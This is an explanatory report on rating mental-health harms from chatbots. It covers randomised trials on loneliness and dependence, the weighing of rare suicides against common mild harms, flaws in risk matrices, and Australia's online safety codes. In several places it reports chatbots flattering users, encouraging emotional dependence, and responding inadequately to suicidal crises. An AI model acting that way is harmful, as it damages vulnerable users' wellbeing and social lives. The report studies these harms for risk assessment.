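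*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is an interview guide for clinicians that focuses on what has changed in a patient's life. Its last part covers how AI has affected the patient's daily routine, work or school, relationships, sleep and treatment. These questions help separate levels 2, 3 and 4. For example, two users might both talk to a companion character for three hours a night, but only one has stopped going to work. The framework has no severity levels, and Hudon and colleagues stress that nobody has validated it and that it is not a tool for predicting risk.

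### Mild effects in randomised trials

Trials of chatbot use mostly provide evidence about the bottom of the impact scale, because researchers usually recruit ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

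Participants rated their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average at the start was 2.22 (standard deviation 0.77). A scale from 1 to 5 measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the minimum.

The differences between the groups were small. Compared with text, the neutral voice lowered loneliness by 0.04 and dependence by 0.07, and the engaging voice lowered them by 0.03 and 0.11. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 compared with a free choice of topic but lowered dependence by 0.06. These figures are adjusted for how long people chatted, which the assigned voice affected, so they are not a purely randomised comparison.

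People who chatted for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, but they chose how long to chat, so the extra chatting may not have caused these differences. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a sixth of the three hours the widow spends with her companion character. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than going without.

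A few people could also have got much worse without the averages changing much. An average rise of 0.03 points in loneliness could mean that everybody became imperceptibly lonelier, or that 3% of people became lonelier by a full point and the rest stayed the same. Psychotherapy trials have the same problem. Rozental and colleagues note that most report only the average outcome and the number of patients who improved, and cite reviews in which 5–10% of patients deteriorated.

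Two newer trials did include people who didn't use a chatbot, but their results conflict. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

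By contrast, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That group also saw more people in person, but general wellbeing did not change. The trial by Guingrich and Graziano was probably too small to detect an effect of that size.

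The result from Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence about chatbots in general than about companions, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It also doesn't support the idea that harm increases with time spent, because the benefit of stopping was unrelated to daily use. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

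Two other trials tested the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to versions of a model that ranged from cold to very warm. After four weeks, the warmer versions increased distress at parting by about 6 points out of 100 but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) was a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people.

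Kirk and colleagues also counted people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. One additional person showed this pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political ones with a cold version. If the same ratio applied to 110,000 users of the invented service's companion characters, 10,000 more would show the pattern. It could be an early sign of dependence, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot has displaced anything in the person's life.

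Longer studies might find larger effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use the service. For now, the average effects in the trials belong at level 1, if they count as injuries at all.

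### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

An assessor might argue that suicide should outrank every other harm, however unlikely it is. Death is permanent and takes away everything else the person could have had, whereas a company can still help a lonely user recover. Minor harms are also so numerous that a company that weighed them against deaths might never give priority to preventing a death.

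The main problem with this argument is the phrase "however unlikely". Taken literally, it means the company must choose a safeguard that prevents one suicide in 10,000 years over one that prevents 500 hospital admissions every year. Milder harms may also lead to deaths. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of dying, so a company that cared only about preventing deaths would still have to consider loneliness. It is more reasonable to give every death the highest impact rating and let likelihood affect how urgently the company acts.

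The opposite approach is to add up all the harms. Kirk and colleagues contrast severe but rare dependence, which damages health and livelihood, with milder and more common overuse, which takes time away from sleep, exercise and other people. A company that looked only at the severe cases could miss most of the total harm. Suppose 100,000 users each lose 2% of their wellbeing for a month. Together they lose the equivalent of 2,000 months, or about 167 years. A 20-year-old who dies instead of living to 80 loses 60 years, so on this count the mild harm is almost three times as bad as the death.

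The strongest objection is that the 167 years is a sum of many small losses. Each user loses the equivalent of about 14 hours, and most people would presumably give up that much to save a stranger's life. The total also depends heavily on the 2% figure, which no trial has measured. If the true loss were 0.2%, the total would fall to about 17 years, less than a third of the loss from the death.

A compromise is to compare only neighbouring levels. For example, the company might decide that 100 injuries at one level are as bad as one injury at the next level up. But these rates multiply across levels, so 100 million slight injuries (100 × 100 × 100 × 100) would equal one injury at level 5. A service with a million users might never reach that number, but ChatGPT, with more than 900 million weekly users, could. At a rate of ten to one, 10,000 slight injuries would be enough. A fixed rate between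 neighbouring levels therefore implies that enough slight injuries can outweigh a death.

How many minor injuries should count as much as one severe injury is a moral judgement, so evidence can't settle it. A company can at least make that judgement visible by reporting the expected number of injuries at each severity level before combining them.

### Benefits to other users

Chatbots may have saved some users' lives. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3%, or about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey is summarised in a review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), but the reviewers had serious concerns about bias in it. The review also cites a test of 29 commercial chatbots in which none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Both findings could be right,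 since a chatbot that handles a crisis badly might still comfort some people.

Suppose that in one year the invented service prevents five suicides and causes two. The case for including benefits in the impact rating is that a rating based on the two deaths alone would not show that the service saves three lives overall. But the people it saves are not the people it harms, and a benefit to one user doesn't make another user's injury less severe. The net figure could also discourage the company from correcting the fault that causes the two deaths, even if a correction that kept the benefit would save five lives overall instead of three.

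Benefits to other users should therefore be weighed later, when deciding whether to accept the risk, as in the medical-device standard. They matter most when a safeguard would remove benefits along with harms. For example, withdrawing the companion characters altogether might prevent the two deaths but allow the other five.

A clinician using AWARE weighs benefits and harms together, because a patient who sleeps less may also be coping better with anxiety. An impact rating can also combine benefits and harms to the same person when both concern the same outcome. If a companion character makes a user lonelier on weekdays but less lonely at weekends, the assessor should rate the overall change in loneliness.

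### Worst credible and average outcomes

Each harm has possible outcomes at all five levels, so the assessor also has to decide which outcome to rate. The worst credible outcome is the most severe one that could reasonably follow, supported by a plausible mechanism and preferably a documented case. Rating it ensures that the company considers the possibility of death. But all three harms can end in death, so they would all get a 5, and the scale would no longer help the company choose between them.

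An average has the opposite problem. In this invented example, two harms each injure 1,000 people:

| Level | People injured by harm A | People injured by harm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 874 |
| 2 | 80 | 126 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average level** | **1.126** | **1.126** |

Harms A and B have the same average, although harm A causes a critical injury and four severe ones, while nobody injured by harm B needs professional care. Averaging and multiplying the scores also both assume that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

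Van Vroonhoven's advice to assess harms of different severity as separate risks avoids both problems. For over-attachment, the company might record the chance that a user stops seeing friends for a month, the chance that a marriage ends and the chance of a suicide attempt. If it has room for only one entry, it should give the worst credible outcome and the likelihood of that outcome. A common mistake is to combine the severity of the worst outcome with the likelihood of any injury. For harm A, that would treat all 1,000 injuries as critical when only one is.

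## Risk matrices and their limits

Many organisations decide which harm to deal with first by combining ratings of each harm's likelihood and impact in a risk matrix. Researchers have begun to rate chatbots in a similar way. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores, from 1 to 7, both how likely a chatbot's advice is to harm a particular user and how severe the harm could be. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses scales of the same length for real conversations about health. *Beyond Chat* (2025) includes a "risk matrix" that rates over-reliance on a chatbot as a high risk, but the table lists only severity, not likelihood.

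### Building a five-by-five matrix

*Model matrix* (2026), from BSO, an organisation that supports health services in Northern Ireland, is a typical risk matrix. The assessor describes the risk by its possible consequence, then scores that consequence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) using a table of descriptions. For patient safety, an injury that needs professional treatment scores 3 and a death scores 5. The assessor then scores the likelihood of that consequence from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and multiplies the two scores. A product of 1 to 3 is a low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate, 8 to 12 is high and 15 to 25 is extreme. Organisations usually colour these bands from green to red and use them to decide who manages the risk and how urgently.

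Whoever designs a matrix chooses where each band starts. NHS Fife, a Scottish health board, multiplies the same scores but calls a 10 "moderate" and a 15 "high". A matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* gives each cell a level from 1 to 5 without multiplying the scores.

BSO's descriptions of likelihood are hard to apply to a service with a million users. A likelihood score of 1 means the consequence will probably never happen, and a 5 means it undoubtedly will. Suppose the chatbot adds nine in a million to each user's yearly chance of dying by suicide. This will almost certainly never affect any particular user, but the company should expect nine extra deaths a year. The overall risk score is therefore 5 if the assessor considers one user and 25 if the assessor considers the whole service.

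Numerical categories avoid this confusion. In the invented matrix below, likelihood means the chance that the chatbot causes the injury to a given user within a year. The company measures impact in units of loss, and each of its five levels covers losses ten times as large as the level below. The unit is arbitrary, and the choice of tenfold steps is a moral judgement. The scores and bands come from BSO.

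| Likelihood per user per year | 1. Under 1 unit | 2. 1 to 10 units | 3. 10 to 100 units | 4. 100 to 1,000 units | 5. Over 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Over 1 in 1,000 | 5 moderate | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| 4. 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 moderate | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| 3. 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 low | 6 moderate | 9 high | 12 high | 15 extreme |
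| 2. 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 2 low | 4 moderate | 6 moderate | 8 high | 10 high |
| 1. Under 1 in a million | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 moderate | 5 moderate |

### Cox's theorem

A matrix is a sound basis for setting priorities only if its colours roughly agree with the size of the risks. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) measures the size of a risk by its expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, and works out what a matrix must look like for its colours to agree with that measure. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proof using scales from 0 to 1, with likelihood increasing up the page and severity to the right.

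Cox's minimum requirement is **weak consistency**, which means every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities up to 0.5 and the red cell to its right covers severities above 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.49 is green, and its expected loss is 0.47. A risk with a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.51 is red, but its expected loss is only 0.28. Some green risks will be larger than some red ones at any shared edge, because the curve that joins risks of equal size slopes downwards and crosses the edge.

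Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left column. The bottom row includes likelihoods close to zero, so even a very severe harm can have a tiny expected loss. For example, a harm with a likelihood of 0.001 and a severity of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.0009. A risk in the green bottom-left corner with a likelihood and severity of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.01, which is about 11 times as large.

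**Betweenness** means that a small rise in likelihood and severity can't move a risk straight from green to red. Another colour has to lie between them, so a two-by-two matrix always fails this requirement.

**Consistent colouring** means that risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this because curves of equal risk pass through several cells, so Cox requires it only for red and green. For example, a cell must be green if some of its risks are as small as those in other green cells and none is as large as any risk in a red cell.

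Under Cox's theorem, a matrix that meets all three conditions has only green cells in its left column and bottom row, and no red cells in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. With three colours, a three-by-three matrix therefore has one possible colouring, in which only the top-right cell is red. A four-by-four matrix also has one, in which the four top-right cells are red. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a five-by-five matrix with categories of equal width has two possible colourings.

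The theorem is troubling for harms that are very severe but very rare, because it requires a death in the lowest likelihood category to be green, like a trivial annoyance, and doesn't allow a death in the next category to be red. This is because the lowest category extends down to zero, so a death with a likelihood of one in two million falls in the same cell as a death with a likelihood of one in a trillion, and no single colour is right for both.

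In BSO's matrix, a death at the lowest likelihood is a moderate risk, which breaks Cox's rule. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, warns that rare catastrophes can "fall off" the grid. It proposes a bigger departure from the rule, giving the worst severity category the highest priority whatever the likelihood. The one-in-a-trillion death would then be red, even though its expected loss is smaller than that of many green risks.

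The company could instead give its lowest likelihood category a floor, such as one in ten million, and record rarer harms separately. Every death in that category would then have an expected loss of at least 0.0001 units, so the company could colour the cell yellow without treating a one-in-a-trillion death the same way. It could also decide to review every plausible route to a death first. This policy is defensible, but it ranks harms by severity, so readers of the matrix need to know that its colours no longer reflect expected loss.

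### Poor resolution and range compression

A five-by-five matrix has 25 cells, but multiplying the scores produces only 14 different results, which BSO sorts into four bands. If two risks are in the same band, the band alone doesn't show which is larger. The ranges of expected loss in neighbouring bands also overlap, so a risk in a higher band may have a smaller expected loss than one in the band below. Cox found that typical matrices have poor resolution, meaning that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

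One limit of risk matrices is range compression: all values in a category get the same score, however far apart they are. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes an oil industry matrix whose top category starts at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score as a loss of $20 million.

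In the chatbot matrix, each bounded category spans a factor of ten, so a cell formed by two of them spans a factor of 100 in expected loss. Cells at the edge can span far more. The top loss category has no upper limit, so a death scores 5 whether the company values it at 2,000 units or two million.

### A matrix that ranks two harms in the wrong order

Range compression can also reverse the order of two risks. In an invented example, the company compares a death by suicide with over-attachment that makes a student fail a year.

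| | Over-attachment | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood per user per year | 1.1 in 1,000 (category 5) | 9 in a million (category 2) |
| Loss per injury | 11 units (category 3) | 9,000 units (category 5) |
| Matrix score | 15 (extreme) | 10 (high) |
| Expected loss per user | 0.0121 units | 0.081 units |
| People injured a year, among a million users | 1,100 | 9 |
| Total expected loss a year | 12,100 units | 81,000 units |

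The matrix ranks over-attachment first, although the expected loss from suicide is almost seven times larger. Over-attachment is only just inside its likelihood and loss categories, so its score overstates its risk. Suicide is near the top of its likelihood category and far above the lower limit of its loss category, but its score would be the same if it were at the bottom of both.

Other ways of scoring don't solve the problem. Adding the category numbers gives 8 for over-attachment and 7 for suicide, which is still the wrong order. The matrix in the NHS standard gives both risks a 4.

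Whether the order is wrong depends on how much loss the company assigns to a death. If it chose 1,200 units instead of 9,000, the expected loss from suicide would be 0.0108 units, and over-attachment would be the larger risk. The expected losses are equal at about 1,344 units. The matrix gives every value over 1,000 the same score, so it hides the moral judgement that determines which risk is larger.

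Multiplying the two scores introduces a further error when the categories rise in powers of ten. Suppose the lowest likelihood category starts at one in ten million and the highest loss category ends at 10,000 units. A harm rated 3 for both likelihood and loss then has an expected loss between 0.0001 and 0.01 units, and so does a harm rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for loss. But the first scores 9, which is high, and the second scores 5, which is moderate, so the matrix underrates the rare, severe harms that most worry the public.

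The order of these two harms also depends on which end of the scale the company calls 1. JPT reports that five of 30 oil industry papers scored the most serious category as 1, so a low product meant high priority. Under that system, the middling harm still scores 9 and the rare, severe one scores 5, so the rare, severe harm now ranks first. Krisper explains that category numbers only show an order, like finishing places in a race, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

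A matrix can also wrongly rank a rare event above a frequent one that causes a greater total loss. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one spilling an ounce five times an hour and the other ten pounds once a week. A matrix from an American military standard would rate the weekly leak higher, although the frequent one loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Finally, the score can miss a large improvement and register a much smaller one. If the company cut the suicides from nine a year to two, the likelihood would stay in category 2 and the score would still be 10. If it cut the over-attachment injuries from 1,100 to 990, the likelihood would fall to category 4 and the risk would drop from extreme to high. In the company's own units, preventing the seven deaths is worth 63,000 and preventing the 110 injuries is worth 1,210.

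### Why severe harms tend to be rare

Any sensible risk matrix will rank one harm above another if it is both more likely and more severe. Errors become common when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe harms tend to be less likely. Most comparisons are then between a more likely harm and a more severe one. The correct ranking depends on the size of both differences, and the matrix's categories discard most of that information.

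Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe an extreme case that Cox devised:

Frequency = z − severity

Suppose the frequency and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high, but its expected loss (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low because it is low on both scales, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless". Whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

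Real risks don't follow such a neat line, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation between likelihood and severity to be common, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. In a guide from Gloucestershire Hospitals, for example, minor falls score 5 or 10 because patients on a ward fall daily, usually with little or no injury. Fractures that need surgery are much rarer and score 4 or 8. Minor falls therefore rank slightly higher, even though a single fracture could do more harm than months of minor falls.

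Chatbot harms may follow the same pattern. Each of the three harms can cause anything from brief distress to death, and the milder outcomes are probably much more common. This is at least consistent with the accounts sent to the Human Line Project, which mention isolation far more often than hospital admission or suicide.

There is less reason to expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated across the three categories of harm. OpenAI estimated that the same share of users show heightened attachment in a given week as show signs of suicidal planning, and nobody has measured how often chatbots cause injuries of each severity. Assessors therefore can't calculate the correlation, but suspecting it is enough reason to pay close attention to rare, severe outcomes, whatever band they fall in.

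### Tests on infections and on readers

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that a blood transfusion could transmit. Most of the frequencies came from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. The researchers judged each infection's severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000 and placed the infection in a four-colour matrix. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that the most frequent infections were always the least severe.

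The matrix did better than Cox's extreme case might suggest, because infections in the higher colour category also had higher expected losses. But range compression was severe. Expected losses within the low category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while TT virus, a real infection with an expected loss of 3, was rated low.

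This is a limited test, with few infections and no real reversals. The calculation used as the correct answer also depends on the researchers' severity scores. It gives an expected loss of 90 for Epstein-Barr virus, which is common but which they rated low in severity, and 0.1 for HIV. Few people would consider Epstein-Barr 900 times as dangerous as HIV in donated blood. A chatbot company that replaced its matrix with a calculation of probability times severity could get equally strange results if it chose its loss units carelessly.

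People also have to be able to understand a matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short text, and answered questions that involved comparing risks. In one experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 of 18 questions right, and those who saw the text got 7.2. The difference was not statistically significant.

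Better labels helped much more. Each category in the experiments stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one below. Participants averaged 10.4 correct answers with the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, compared with 7.6 with the labels 1 to 5. All of them had been told about the fivefold steps, but those with the ordinary labels had to remember them. The larger numbers made it slightly harder to read off a single risk, and they might make a rough estimate look precise.

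Labels of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in the chatbot matrix would show that a death can be thousands of times worse than a bad evening. But they wouldn't correct the reversal, because multiplying them would give over-attachment a million points and suicide 100,000.

Colour can mislead readers too. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that worked on communicating risk, describes studies in which people were biased towards actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Those who were best with numbers were the most likely to show this bias. In the chatbot matrix, a reader with this bias might well fund the safeguard that moves over-attachment from red to orange instead of the one that prevents seven deaths without changing a colour. The Winton Centre recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

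### The case for keeping matrices

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the consultant Julian Talbot (2017) argues that critics expect too much of matrices, which are meant to support decisions, not make them. He says a matrix keeps a workshop on track and gets people to discuss what could go wrong, which can be more useful than the rating itself. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and it rarely matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot also objects that critics tend to test poorly defined matrices in isolation, which isn't how competent people use them.

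Talbot's main remedy is to define the risks and categories precisely. A good risk description includes the consequence, the asset at risk, the source and the event. The entry "emotional over-attachment" specifies none of these clearly. A better entry would be "an adult who lives alone stops seeing friends for a month after a companion character repeatedly asks her to stay and talk". Two teams rating that entry would at least have the same harm in mind. Like van Vroonhoven, Talbot also recommends separate entries for injuries of different severity.

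Defining the scales more precisely would fix some problems with risk matrices, such as one assessor rating the chance of harm per user while another rates it across the service. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* describes a likelihood of 4 as "meaningful risk", which one rater might take to mean 1% and another 30%. A numerical range would prevent that disagreement. Talbot expects independent teams with good definitions to reach similar ratings, but offers no data to show that they do.

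However, precise definitions can't remove range compression or reversals. The categories in the over-attachment and suicide example have exact numerical boundaries, and the matrix still puts the two harms in the wrong order. Adding the two scores can also produce a different ranking from multiplying them. Talbot's matrix adds them, and he writes that multiplying would work just as well for setting priorities. But a harm with scores of 1 and 5 ranks above a harm with scores of 2 and 3 when the company adds (6 to 5), and below it when the company multiplies (5 to 6).

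The evidence that matrices improve decisions is also thin. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do, and argue that people who recommend matrices should have to prove it. Talbot has a commercial interest in the question, having helped build a risk assessment product that includes matrices. Vatanpour and colleagues take a middle position that fits the evidence better. They would use the matrix to start a discussion, but not to make the decision.

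The invented service could use a matrix in a meeting of clinicians, engineers and managers to find out where they disagree. If a clinician puts suicide in likelihood category 4 and an engineer puts it in category 1, the matrix is useful because it prompts them to argue about why. The risk register should then record their estimates and reasons as well as the matrix colour.

### Ranges, distributions and decision rules

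The simplest alternative is to record a numerical range instead of a category. Rather than "category 2", the company would write that the chatbot may cause between one and 80 suicides per million users a year. The range shows the assessor's uncertainty, which a category hides, and it can span more than one category. It is also easy to revise as evidence improves.

A probability distribution also shows how plausible each value in the range is. Krisper recommends estimating a distribution for each input, drawing random values from them many thousands of times, and calculating the loss each time. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that the loss will be greater than any given amount. For example, if the expected number of suicides were known to be nine a year and the deaths were independent, there would be about a 94% chance of at least five, a 41% chance of at least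 ten and a 4% chance of at least 15. A company could compare this curve with the losses it is prepared to accept.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that placing a risk in a matrix also requires estimates, which people then force into categories. This responds to defenders of matrices, who often say that the data for such calculations don't exist. Experts are more useful if they help build a model. In Wall's earthquake example, geologists describe how often earthquakes occur and how strong they are, engineers relate strength to damage, and a simulation combines these into a range of costs over 20 years. Work on the harm chain can be divided in a similar way. The company can supply the number of users, testers can estimate the rate of bad replies, and clinicians can give a range for the chance of injury.

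Wall adds that no model of outcomes is enough without the decision-maker's preferences. In the earthquake example, the same range of costs is a significant risk to someone who regards any cost above 20 as a loss, but not to someone whose threshold is above about 27.8. A company assessing a chatbot likewise has to state how much it wants to avoid each outcome. Neither simulation nor a matrix can supply these preferences, such as how much weight to give a death.

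The results of these methods are still guesses when the inputs are guesses. Suppose the company's best estimates are the expected losses from the worked example, 0.081 units for suicide and 0.0121 for over-attachment, and it is 90% sure that each true value is within a factor of ten of its estimate. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, suicide has about an 83% chance of being the larger risk. If the company is instead 90% sure only that each true value is within a factor of 100, the chance falls to about 68%. The unmeasured links in the harm chain can by themselves change an estimate 500-fold, so the real uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases.

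A 68% chance is little better than a coin toss, but it is more informative than ranking 15 over 10 with no indication of uncertainty. The calculation also shows which guess affects the result most, so the company knows what to measure next. But the ranges come from the same people who would have filled in the matrix. If they are overconfident, their ranges will be too narrow, and a smooth curve may make the result look more reliable than it is. It helps to have several people estimate the ranges separately and to publish the widest range as well as the average.

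An explicit decision rule states in advance what the company will do at each level of risk. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) presents such a rule for weather warnings. It keeps the matrix but defines every category numerically, and the forecaster gives a probability for each level of severity instead of choosing one cell. The forecaster then issues the highest warning that any of these probabilities triggers, so two forecasters with the same probabilities will always issue the same warning.

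Some weather warnings use nested severity levels, so that "moderate" means moderate or worse. Suppose a warning requires a 10% chance. Without nesting, a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would produce no warning, while one with an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse would. With nesting, the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, so it triggers a warning. A chatbot company could likewise estimate the chance of an injury at level 3 or worse, at level 4 or worse, and at level 5. It would need thresholds much lower than 10%, since a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death per user means an average of one death a year among a million users.

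Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score forecasts against what happened, which rewards forecasters for giving honest probabilities. The chatbot company can't score its estimates of suicides this way because it can't observe which injuries its replies caused. It could still score predictions about things it can observe, such as the share of risky exchanges in next month's sample that will receive a bad reply, and give more weight to the forecasters who predict well.

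Decision rules can help even when estimates are poor, because they can specify what to do when a likelihood is uncertain. For example, the company might act on any possible cause of death unless it has good evidence that the likelihood is below one in a million per user per year. It would then act on a suicide risk somewhere between one and 80 in a million without first having to agree on a best estimate. But such a rule flags almost every severe harm for which the evidence is weak, so the company still has to choose which to address first.

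Even an accurate ranking wouldn't settle that choice. Cox points out that risk categories can't show where to spend money, because that depends on how much each measure reduces a risk. Suppose two safeguards cost the same. One would cut over-attachment injuries by 90%, saving 10,890 units a year, and the other would cut suicides by 5%, saving 4,050. The company would do more good by starting with over-attachment, although suicide is by far the larger risk.

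## Risk levels used by regulators and reviewers

Regulators and product reviewers also give chatbots risk levels, which often determine what happens next. In Australia, a company may have to check its users' ages if its service is rated "high". The children's media group Common Sense Media rates a product "unacceptable" to tell parents that no child should use it. China requires companies to assess their services but does not sort them into levels. The three schemes measure different things, so one service can get results that seem to conflict.

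### Australia's online safety codes

Australia's codes on age-restricted material began to apply to chatbots on 9 March 2026. Industry associations drafted the codes, and eSafety, the national online safety regulator, registered and enforces them. According to its guide for companies, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), eSafety can direct a company to comply with a code it has breached, and a court can fine a company that ignores the direction. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* puts the maximum penalty at A$54.6 million.

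eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2025) covers companion chatbots built into social media. Stand-alone chatbots come under its *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), which covers both companion services and general chatbots if they can generate restricted material. Covering both types fits the way children use chatbots. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Only 8% had ever used a companion service, but 54% of those who had used any chatbot had used one for "companion-type purposes", such as advice about their health or talking about their feelings.

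Under both codes, the company rates the risk that Australian children will use the chatbot to generate each of five kinds of material:

- online pornography
- other highly explicit sexual material
- self-harm material
- shocking or gratuitous images of real or realistic violence
- encouragement of or instructions for serious violence

A high risk puts the chatbot in Tier 1 for that material, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. The same chatbot can be in Tier 1 for self-harm material and Tier 3 for violence. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which contains the definitions common to all the codes, defines self-harm material as restricted material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or an eating disorder.

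The tier determines the company's duties. For a stand-alone chatbot, the main ones are:

| Duty | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check ages, and keep children out of the service or away from the material | Yes, where feasible and practicable | Either this or the next duty | No |
| Prevent the chatbot from generating the material, test the model regularly and correct it | No | Either this or the previous duty | No |
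| Enforce clear terms, take reports from users, employ or have access to skilled safety staff, and publish what the company does to protect children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provide reporting tools inside the service and a page that lists counselling services | Yes | No | No |
| Look for ways to reduce the risk before a major change that would increase it | Yes | No | No |

Acceptable ways to meet the age-check duty include photo identification, credit card checks and software that estimates age from a face, but asking users to state their age is not enough. The codes aim to protect children, so a Tier 1 chatbot that reliably admits only adults can meet this duty without changing what it writes to them.

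### How a company reaches its rating

The company must write down a plan and method before it starts, and the people who carry out the assessment must have relevant skills and experience. Afterwards it must record the result and the reasons for it. The method has to consider what the service does, what it is for and how many people use it. Where relevant, the company must also take into account:

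- whether it permits the material, and how much of its content the material is likely to make up
- the ages of its users, and how many Australian adults and children are active each month
- how likely a child is to generate the material, and how likely a significant number of children are to use the service
- its terms of use and any safeguards already in place
- likely changes to the service and their effects
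- official safety guidance and similar laws in other countries

Companies had to complete their first assessment within six months of the code taking effect, which for chatbots meant by September 2026. They must repeat it if they make a change that would move the service into a higher tier.

The assessment rates residual risk, the risk that remains after existing safeguards are taken into account, which creates a circular problem. A company with effective age checks could rate its service as low risk, which would put it in Tier 3, where the code doesn't require age checks. If the company then removed the checks, it would have to assess the service again and would presumably end up in a higher tier. The code also excludes generative services from the chatbot category altogether if their controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". This exclusion gives companies a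 good reason to build effective filters, but it also encourages them to overrate the filters they have.

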